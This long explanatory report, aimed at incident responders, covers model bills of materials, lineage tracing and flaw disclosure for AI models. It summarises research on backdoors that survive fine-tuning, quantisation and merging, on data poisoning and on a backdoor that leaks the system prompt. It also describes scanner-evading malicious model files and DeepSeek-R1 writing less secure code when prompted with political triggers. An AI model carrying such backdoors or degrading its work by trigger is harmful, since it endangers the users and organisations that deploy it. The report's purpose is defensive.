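The zeros are somewhat suspect. Developers on Hugging Face often describe what a model is for, so the complete absence of this information from nearly 98,000 bills suggests that the generator failed to pick it up. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have affected which fields appear. The scores are also slightly inflated, because 20 of the 100 points are for fields that every bill had, such as the format's name.

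A bigger problem for responders is that the score doesn't measure what they need. The fields in the study include neither a hash of the weights nor the base model, so a bill could reach the top score and still not help responders match a warning or trace a copy. Many of the 269 models that reached it were compressed or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen, and a responder would want to know which model each came from. Every bill had a name and version, which is enough to start a search, but the insurance company's case shows that a search by name can go badly.

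Organisations can probably produce better bills of materials for models they train themselves. Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) built a tool, described in *AIGen*, that takes settings and results directly from MLflow and uses a language model to fill in the descriptive fields of an SPDX bill. The team rated 91% of the 124 fields it produced for eight open-source projects perfect or good. Fields copied from structured records were consistently perfect, while those written by the language model sometimes contained invented details. Third-party models are harder to document automatically. In a 2024 trial at a large software company, described in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), automatic collection filled only 40% of their fields.

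### Signed records of training

Suppliers normally write the bills for their own products, and nothing in the format stops them from making mistakes or lying. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, tried to solve this by having the training platform write the bill. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and some settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the bill with a key the developer does not hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the bill is genuine and that the model file is the one it describes.

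The platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files. A training run of 100 passes through the data took about 231 seconds on average, and writing the bill added 0.38 seconds. This added time averaged between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds however long the training was. But these were small models on one ordinary computer, and writing the bill for a large language model would take longer, if only because its weights take minutes to hash.

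The signature does not show that the training data was clean, and Vandendriessche and colleagues say that well-formed poisoned data would get through. But if somebody later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, searching the records for its hash would find every model the platform trained on it. The drawback is that developers cannot run their own training code. The prototype accepts only certain kinds of TensorFlow job, which rules out most work on language models. It also covers only training, and the team left deployment and the linking of separate bills into a full lineage for future work.

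### Do the bills shorten the search?

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that bills of materials will shorten response times to vulnerabilities and breaches. CISA expects organisations with bills of materials to respond significantly faster than those without, but neither agency gives a figure.

The best available numbers come from Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (May 2026). They built a system for secure research environments, where scientists analyse sensitive data such as health records. Small programs list the software before a job starts, monitor what the job loads as it runs, and hash the model and the results. The system then looks up every component in two public vulnerability databases. Across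 17 workflows with 6,520 software components, it matched 181 different vulnerabilities. Of the matches it reported, 96.2% were correct, and it found 91.4% of those it should have. Looking up one bill of about 300 components took 2.3 seconds on average. Analysts spent 41 minutes on each round of checks, down from 110.

These results are consistent with the 92.0% false-alarm rate in the study by Zhou and colleagues, since a scanner can correctly identify a vulnerable library in a program that never uses the vulnerable part. But they support only some of what the agencies promise. The 69 minutes were saved on checking formats, comparing dependencies and looking up vulnerabilities, under controlled conditions. Radanliev and colleagues did not time a search for running copies of a bad model, and the 181 vulnerabilities were in software, not model weights. One field in their bills would help with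 such a search. It records the hash of the container image, the packaged environment in which the job ran, and an organisation that logs which images its servers start could look for that hash in its logs.

Critics object that the bills mostly list libraries. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) say in *TAIBOM* that SPDX and CycloneDX record fixed dependencies, match vulnerabilities only to software packages, and don't check the running system. They propose their own format, with signed links from the data to the weights to the system that uses them, so they have a reason to stress the faults of the existing ones. CycloneDX can record a model's ancestors, as the insurance company's bill does, but the criticism fairly describes how people use the formats. In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, 22% of the components were specific to AI and appeared only when the researchers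 extended the ordinary list to cover them.

The evidence that bills go stale is weaker. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) found that 16% of the SPDX bills it examined used a version of the format from May 2020, but an old format can hold current information. The same study found serious flaws in listed components that stayed unpatched for months, which suggests that people publish bills but don't act on them. Staleness is also fairly easy to detect if the bill contains a hash, because a mismatch with the hash of the file on the server means the bill or the file has changed. Generating a new bill automatically each time a model enters the registry would prevent most staleness.

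A partial bill can therefore save time if it includes the right fields. The hashes of a model and its ancestors are more useful in an incident than all the fields on ethics and energy use. But a partial bill cannot show that a system is unaffected. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is not on the list, but they can conclude this only if the list is complete. Even the system that Radanliev and colleagues built missed about one match in twelve, mostly because of undocumented dependencies and unclear version numbers. A responder who finds no match in the bills should still check the machines.

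## How does a flaw pass to fine-tuned, compressed and merged copies?

A flaw in a model's weights often passes to models made from it, but not always, so responders have to test each one. They also need a way to find these models other than matching file hashes, because any change to the weights changes the hash.

People derive new models from old ones in five common ways:

| Change | What happens to the weights | Does a search for the bad hash find the copy? |
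|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training shifts many or all of them, mostly by small amounts | No |
| Adapter | The base weights stay as they were, and a small extra file modifies their effect | Yes, unless someone merges the adapter into the base and saves the result |
| Quantisation | Software rounds them to lower precision | No |
| Merging | Software blends the weights of two or more models | No |
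| Distillation | A new model, usually with fresh weights, learns to imitate the old one's answers | No |

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning removes some backdoors and leaves others working, depending largely on how the attacker planted them. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), after further training on clean data, the trigger for a simple backdoor worked 0% of the time in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and less than 5% of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion. Triggers that the researchers had optimised to last still worked after the same training.

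The backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) partly survived fine-tuning. It made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives it, whenever the input met a condition on length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a team that tested only sorting accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

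Backdoors can survive fine-tuning because ordinary training data looks nothing like the trigger, so training on it has little effect on how the model responds to the trigger. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) gives this explanation for a backdoor that makes a model reveal the data somebody later fine-tunes it on. Ten passes through that data did not weaken the backdoor, and the extracted text matched the real data more closely with each added pass.

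Developers of AI agents often train a model in several rounds, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the first round weakened backdoors without eliminating them, and the second did not consistently weaken them further. In one setting, the backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% in a model with 30 billion weights, and from 34% to 42% in a model with 7 billion weights and a more persistent backdoor. These rates came from samples of about 100 inputs, so the increases could be due to chance. In another case, the backdoor still worked on 2 of 100 triggered inputs after both rounds. At that rate, a tester who knew the trigger and tried it 50 times would have a more than one-in-three chance of missing the backdoor.

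The poison can also enter much earlier, during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. With one of their two methods, the backdoor survived every later round of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and it worked more often in larger models. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored about the same on standard benchmarks as the clean one (an average of 58.5% versus 58.3%). *Malice in Agentland* (2025) also reports that backdoors persisted through extensive fine-tuning on clean data, although a quarter to a half of the data used to plant them was poisoned.

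Most of these models are small, and the researchers often built the backdoors to be hard to remove, so the figures may overstate how often a real backdoor would last. It still makes sense to treat a fine-tuned copy as suspect until somebody has tested it.

Adapter training updates far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning and leaves the base weights unchanged, so it is probably less likely to disturb a backdoor. Copies that use adapters are at least easy to find by the hash of the base file.

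### Quantisation, merging and distillation

Quantisation changes each weight only slightly, so most of a model's behaviour carries over, including its faults. It can also activate a dormant fault. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that stay inactive at full precision until someone quantises the model.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of fine-tuned and compressed copies of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which the researchers had built to turn unsafe when merged with another model. The attack never worked on the model as released. It worked 0.83% of the time after light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. After rounding to eight bits per weight, it worked 72.5% of the time in one test condition and 91.67% in another. The rounding also damaged the model's ordinary safety training,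 so the backdoor may not explain the whole increase. A clean result on the full-precision original still does not show that a compressed copy is safe, so responders need to test the file that is actually running.

Merging is roughly a weighted sum, as Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, explain. For two models fine-tuned from the same base, a common method is:

merged = base + a × (model 1 − base) + b × (model 2 − base)

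The numbers a and b set how much of each model's fine-tuning goes into the result. If the flaw arrived with model 1's fine-tuning, merging multiplies that change by a, and at a = 0.3 the flaw may well stop working. Blending a suspect model with a clean one is a known defence for this reason, but it requires a clean model. If the flaw was in the base, both models probably have it, and merging does little to dilute it. An attacker can also plan for merging, as with the Llama model above, which behaved safely until somebody merged it with another.

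Distillation copies no weights, so a flaw can pass only through the answers that the new model is trained on. Evidence of this is more limited. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Cheng and colleagues in which specially built backdoors passed from the old model to the new one. A typical backdoor seems less likely to pass, because the prompts used for distillation would rarely contain its trigger. Unsafe behavior that appears in everyday answers could pass more easily.

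A derived copy can also be less safe than the original, even if the original is sound. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without hurting its performance on tasks (reported in Markovic, 2026, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*). A jailbreak that fails on the original may therefore work on the copy.

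### Searching a family of models

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) describes lineage as a directed graph. Each model is a point, with an arrow to every model made from its weights. A merged model has an arrow from each of its parents. The arrows never form a loop, because no model can be its own ancestor.

Suppose the invented insurance company wants to find everything made from the bad public model, whose hash is 9f3c. The true family looks like this:

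```
public model (9f3c): has the backdoor
|-- claims-reader-small (e61b): quantised
|-- claims-chat (77d0): fine-tuned
|     |-- claims-mix (b3f4): merged with a clean model
|-- phone-notes (10ca): fine-tuned by a contractor, parent not declared
      |-- phone-notes-small (8e42): quantised
```

If the company searches its bills of materials as before, first for 9f3c and then for each new hash, it finds claims-reader-small and claims-chat on the first pass, claims-mix on the second, and nothing new on the third.

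The search misses phone-notes because the contractor left the parent field empty. It also misses phone-notes-small, whose own record is correct, because a missing arrow hides every model below it. If the company later establishes that phone-notes came from the public model, it can add the arrow and run the search again, which will find both phone-notes and its compressed copy.

The backdoor may not work in claims-mix, since one of its parents is clean. Responders should check a flawed model's parents in the graph as well as its descendants. If the first warning had been about claims-chat, the flaw might have come from its parent, which would put the parent's other descendants at risk.

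Knowing a model's lineage can also help with testing. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that one backdoor detection method compares a model's weights with those of its base, and works less well without the base weights.

### How much lineage people declare

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the model families declared on Hugging Face. Among 1.86 million models, they found 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, and 40,922 grandparent-grandchild pairs. Some families had nearly 40 generations.

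IBM's Granite 3.1 shows why a search has to go past the first generation. The base model had 146 declared descendants over five generations, but only 18 were direct children, so a search that stopped there would have found about one in eight. Only two of those children had children of their own, and both were fine-tuned models. Quantised copies and adapters rarely lead to further models, so responders who are short of time should follow the fine-tuned branches first.

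These counts include only the links that developers declared. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face had a tag naming a base model, which agrees with Horwitz and colleagues' figure of under 30%. Some of the others were trained from scratch and have no parent, so nobody knows how many links are missing.

A declared parent can also be wrong. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the tag naming the parent is optional and unverified. Their example is Llama3-V, which turned out in June 2024 to be largely a copy of a different model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Developers seldom catch such errors because they tend to judge a base model by its metadata and reputation rather than by inspecting the files, according to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026).

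If the tag is missing, responders can read the model card, the page where a developer describes the model. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), the names that a simple program extracted from the card's text included the true base model in 54.3% of 2,055 cases. The rate for undeclared models is probably lower, since all of these cases had a base model already on record. Laufer and colleagues also found that a parent's card was, on average, about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models had cards with wording typical of automatically generated text.

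### Comparing weights

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them, whereas models trained separately start from different random numbers and their weights stay largely unrelated. Software can therefore test whether one model descends from another by lining up their weights and measuring how well they match.

A correlation between two models' weight statistics means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Qwen.

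Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool that reports such baselines with every result. It takes around two minutes and reads only samples of a model's weights, about 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. It picked the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Those comparisons were not fully independent, but even if they had been, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

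The tool can recognise many quantised copies. A four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. At four bits, though, the tool can't distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one. Given a list of possible parents for a merged model, it can also estimate how much each one contributed, and in one case its estimates were all within 0.011 of the published proportions. It failed to match a model whose developers had added layers, because the model's layers no longer lined up with its parent's.

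In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) showed how to calculate an exact probability for a match. The units inside a layer of a model have no natural order, and shuffling them leaves the model's answers unchanged. If two models are independent, the tenth unit in a layer of one should therefore resemble the tenth unit in the same layer of the other no more than it resembles any other unit there. If the units do match up in order, the models almost certainly share an origin. The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 design. One of these models had been trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or parts of words) than its base model.

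Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat that test by shuffling the model's units. Zhu and colleagues' second version realigns the units first and works across different designs, but it no longer gives exact probabilities. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses a score that shuffling doesn't affect. In tests on small models, the score separated related from unrelated models perfectly, and it correctly sorted ten public models with the Llama 2 design.

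Matching weights show that two models are related, but not which came first. If phone-notes matches the public model, the company needs dates or other records to work out the order. A distilled model will score as unrelated to the model it imitates, even if it has learned that model's faults. None of these tests shows whether a flaw is still present in the copy.

### Cisco's study of renamed models

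In an August 2026 study, Chang and colleagues from Cisco and the company VAIL examined whether a model's descent can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed it. They chose NVIDIA's Nemotron family because NVIDIA documents which of these models it built on Alibaba's Qwen, which on Meta's Llama, and which on its own weights.

The researchers used two methods to find similar models. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool described in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), compared weights and listed the 15 most similar models in a catalogue of 184. VAIL compared how models respond to fixed inputs and listed the 100 most similar in a catalogue of 1,159. The researchers then counted the Qwen models on each list.

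| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Average Qwen share, by weights (range) | Average Qwen share, by behaviour (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0–0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented lineage in both columns, and the order is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ranges overlap heavily. By weights, the models built on Qwen and those built on NVIDIA's own weights both ranged from 7% to 33%, so a responder could not use this count to tell whether a particular Nemotron model came from Qwen. Comparing two models directly, as Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does, is more useful in an incident.

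The study is more useful as a warning about inventories. Cisco notes that an inventory organised by publisher may miss relationships between models from different companies. A company that responded to a Qwen flaw by listing its Alibaba models would miss all 27 Qwen-based Nemotron models in VAIL's catalogue.

The behavioural method also showed that NVIDIA's own models resembled Qwen more than the catalogue would predict. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the resemblance even if the models share no weights. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether this or something else, such as differences between the two catalogues, was the cause.

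### When only outputs are visible

Customers of a hosted model cannot compare its weights with those of another model. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that uses only a model's answers. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and records the first token each one produces. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the tester concludes that the suspect descends from that parent.

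On two collections totalling more than 600 models, with 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the true matches, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. Adding prompts found more descendants but also produced more false alarms, because the test began to detect similarities between models trained on similar data. Using only the 500 prompts on which the known models disagreed most gave similar accuracy. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. When four were picked at random from the more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct.

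The test would probably do worse on a commercial service. The largest model in the study had 4 billion weights, and the method assumes nobody is trying to disguise a model's origin. A hosted service may also add instructions to each prompt or filter the answers. VAIL's method uses the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which providers seldom return in full.

Even a strong match in outputs doesn't prove that one model descends from another, since both may have learned from the same data or the same teacher. A match is also weak evidence about backdoors, because random prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. A failure to match is even weaker evidence, because the test missed 10–20% of true descendants under good conditions. For an important application, the customer should ask the provider to state in writing which base model it used.

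## How do the people running a model learn that it is bad?

People who run ordinary software usually learn of a flaw from a scanner, which compares their programs with a public list of known vulnerabilities. Flaws in a model's weights or behaviour rarely get onto that list. Someone running a bad model is more likely to learn of it from a security firm's blog, and may not learn of it at all.

### From report to fix in ordinary software

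A researcher who finds a flaw like the one in vLLM's image handling reports it privately to the developers. The researcher can also report it to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has taken reports since 1988. By custom, the researcher then keeps the flaw secret for a few months while the developers write a fix.

An authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, in this case CVE-2026-22778, and publishes a record. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the identifier lets different parties be confident they are discussing the same vulnerability. Once scanners have the range of affected versions, they raise alerts, and engineers install a later version.

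Each step has a weaker equivalent for models:

| Step | Flaw in software | Flaw in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Report | To the developers or a coordinator | To the developer or the hosting site, if it accepts such reports |
| Identifier | A CVE | Usually none |
| What is affected | A range of versions | At best, the hashes of particular files |
| Alert | From a scanner, automatically | From the provider, the press or a researcher's blog |
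| Fix | A later version | Possibly nothing to install |

The version range is the hardest part to reproduce. Software releases come in order, so one line in a record can cover a hundred of them. Copies derived from a model have no such order, and not all of them inherit its flaw, so a warning can't give a range and can only list the files that somebody has tested.

### Why models seldom get a CVE

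A flaw in AI software can get a CVE identifier in the ordinary way, as the vLLM flaws did. It is less clear whether a flaw in a model's weights or behaviour can. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, cites guidance that the programme published in February 2025 on identifiers for AI-related vulnerabilities. By October 2025 a working group had drafted a playbook that covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves, but set no rule for the rest. The programme's forum on AI in July 2026 dealt instead with the growing number of software flaws that AI tools find, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026).

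NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest case for keeping models off the CVE list. It argues that jailbreaks and leaks of training data affect all models, so a CVE for one model would give its users no information they could act on. If a pickle file runs malicious code, NVIDIA blames the format and the software that loads it, and it thinks tampered weights should mostly be handled by checking where a file came from. It concedes that a CVE may be justified in one case, when somebody has deliberately backdoored a model through its training data, because people can track the poisoned weights as a distinct artifact.

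NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer. Its point about jailbreaks is still a good one, since a CVE for a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks would stay open for as long as anyone used the model. But an identifier can be useful without a patch. CVE records also cover abandoned software that nobody will repair, because the people still running it need to know to remove it. The same reasoning would apply to a bad model, whether or not somebody planted the flaw.

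### Malicious files on Hugging Face

A malicious file should be the easiest kind of bad model to warn people about, because it has an exact hash. In January 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two repositories on Hugging Face whose pickle files could give an attacker remote control of a machine that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked the files as unsafe, because the attacker had packaged them in a way that the scanner could not read properly, although the code inside could still run. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI and reported the files on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed its scanner to detect the technique.

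That was quick, but the 24 hours are counted from the report, not the upload. As with the malicious files that Düzgün found in 2026, removal did not help anyone who already had a copy. If the code had run on their machine, the attacker might still have had access to that machine. ReversingLabs did not report any notice to earlier downloaders, and Hugging Face would often not have known whom to tell, since people can download most public models without an account.

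Those people could learn of the problem only by coming across the public report from ReversingLabs. It lists the SHA-1 hashes of four files and the internet address that the malicious code contacted. An organisation could search its machines for the files and its network logs for the address. The network search is more urgent because a match suggests that the code ran. SHA-1 is an older type of hash, so a company whose load log holds SHA-256 hashes would find no match there even if it had loaded one of the files. It would have to hash its stored models again with SHA-1.

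ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the technique than a real campaign, so few people may have been affected. An organisation whose registry records where each model came from doesn't have to wait for a public report. It can run a daily script to check whether each source page still exists. A missing page would be a reason to investigate, although repositories also disappear for harmless reasons.

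### A weakness with no file to remove

In November 2025, CrowdStrike published a warning about a much more widely used model, but it gave users less to act on. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive, even though those subjects had nothing to do with the code.

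CrowdStrike, a security company, ran its own copy of DeepSeek's full 671-billion-weight model so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the result. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, which described who the code was for. One version might mention a financial institution and another an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike sent each combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model then scored the security of every answer from 1 to 5. Compared with a person who scored 85 of the answers by the same method, the second model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

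Without trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% for the control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. The increase is also less certain than the total of 30,250 answers suggests, because each version of the system prompt produced only 250. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about two of 120 comparisons. The wider pattern is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several triggers, and mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all made the code less secure.

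In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group. Every attempt had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have led the model to associate certain names with something bad, which affected its work in general. If so, the fault would not qualify for a CVE even under NVIDIA's exception, which covers only deliberate poisoning. The fault still seems specific to one family of models, and an identifier could help people find them. CrowdStrike also tested a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and found largely the same bias, often in a more extreme form. This is direct evidence that distillation can pass on a fault in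 everyday behaviour.

The report mentions no corrected version of either model. DeepSeek has released newer models since R1, but someone would have to repeat the test on them to show that they fix this fault. CrowdStrike advises testing a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where it will be used. For a company that already runs DeepSeek-R1, that means finding the endpoints that write code, checking what their system prompts mention, and having someone review the code they have produced.

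### New channels for reporting flaws

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (March 2025) called for legal protection for outside researchers and a shared system for handling their reports. The same month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other.

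A working tool, FLARE-AI, followed in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a website where anyone can report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system. A flaw in one model often exists in others, and reporting it separately to a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more. FLARE-AI asks for six to 30 pieces of information and turns them into a single machine-readable report that can go to every developer, coordinator and database concerned. At launch it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

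CERT/CC is one place to report a flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the institute that runs the centre, as saying that it can issue CVE identifiers and public notes to inform affected companies and users. Under most reporting schemes, only the developer hears from the finder. A public note could also reach an insurance company that keeps a copy of the model on its own server, though someone there would still have to match the note to the file.

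Many reports do not reach the developer. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google argues that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a serious jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

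Confidentiality agreements may also prevent customers from ever learning that a model they relied on had a serious weakness. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons forbid researchers to publish their findings without consent, and Anthropic's terms apply even after the weakness is fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks does not require such an agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

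### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

That programme began after the US government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 over a jailbreak whose severity was in dispute. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
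|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with | A single vulnerability | Many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort a working attack takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
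| Discoverability: how easily attackers can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted researcher keeps | It is already public |

A more detailed draft from Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix will be available soon, but they cannot lower it.

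A jailbreak's score depends on when somebody calculates it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer would score zero. A score can also become too low, because a secret jailbreak is easier to obtain once somebody posts it online.

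The scale should help developers and governments decide how urgently to act, but it is less useful to customers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that one jailbreak poses very different risks in a customer-service chatbot than in a model with access to a company's production systems. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and has the same limitation. A customer would have to combine the published score with its own record of what each endpoint can reach.

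In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as reported by Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. These criteria are close to Anthropic's first three.

Even with a different host, developers would still be grading their own flaws, which is the main objection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a shared scale, but they say that developers have a reason to understate severity because a successful jailbreak harms their reputation. The dispute over Fable 5 shows how much the choice of criteria can matter. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken one, which would mean a low score for capability gain under the scale it then proposed. The criterion is sensible, since a jailbreak that adds nothing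 to existing tools does little harm. But a developer that decides which tools count as comparable can strongly influence the score, and the rule against lowering a calculated level doesn't prevent the developer from calculating a low one.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, alert every affected developer and publish how long fixes take. The Resilient Cyber article would put a body such as OWASP in charge of the scale. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, though the article's author is a founding member of that project. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would have two US government bodies reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Government graders would not share the developers' interest in a low score, but they might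 be too quick to assume the worst. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 before the severity of the jailbreak was settled.

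## What happens when a provider pulls or rolls back a hosted model?

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from every customer within hours, because it controls how requests reach the model. Applications that request the withdrawn version by its exact name then get errors until somebody changes the name. Other applications may switch to a different model without any action by the customer.

### Fixed versions and aliases

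Each request to a hosted model includes the name of the model the customer wants. The provider's routing software looks up the name and passes the request to a server running that version. To withdraw a version, the provider can block its name, so that requests fail, or point the name at another version, which then answers the requests. Either change can take effect with the next request.

The effect on customers depends partly on which kind of model name they use. A dated name such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 refers to one fixed version, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated version. In 2025 Anthropic typically pointed its aliases to a new version within a week of its release, and it advised customers to use dated names in production.

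Some names without dates refer to fixed versions, though, and aren't aliases. From its 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic leaves out the date but keeps the weights and configuration behind each name fixed. Any updated version gets a new name, so a customer using claude-sonnet-4-6 has to switch to that new name to get a fix.

Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. Microsoft, which sells access to models from OpenAI and others, lets customers with standard deployments choose what should happen:

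| Customer's choice | When a new version becomes the default | When Microsoft retires the customer's version |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic upgrades | Nothing changes | Requests fail |
| Upgrade when the current version expires | Nothing changes | The deployment moves to the next version |
| Upgrade to each new default | The deployment moves | The deployment moves, if it has not already |

Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default and keeps the previous major version until its retirement date, so customers can switch back.

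Automatic upgrades deliver fixes without any work by the customer, but they can also introduce new faults. Pinning the application to one version avoids surprises, but leaves the customer on a flawed model until somebody acts. For an important application, pinning is probably better if the customer has already tested a substitute.

Planned retirements give customers time to do that. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Requests to a retired model return an error. Customers can find the applications they need to change by downloading a record of their usage by model and by API key (the credential an application uses to identify itself). On 14 April 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June, 62 days later. Make, an automation service, told its users in *Anthropic Claude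 model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that their workflows would fail unless they replaced the two models themselves.

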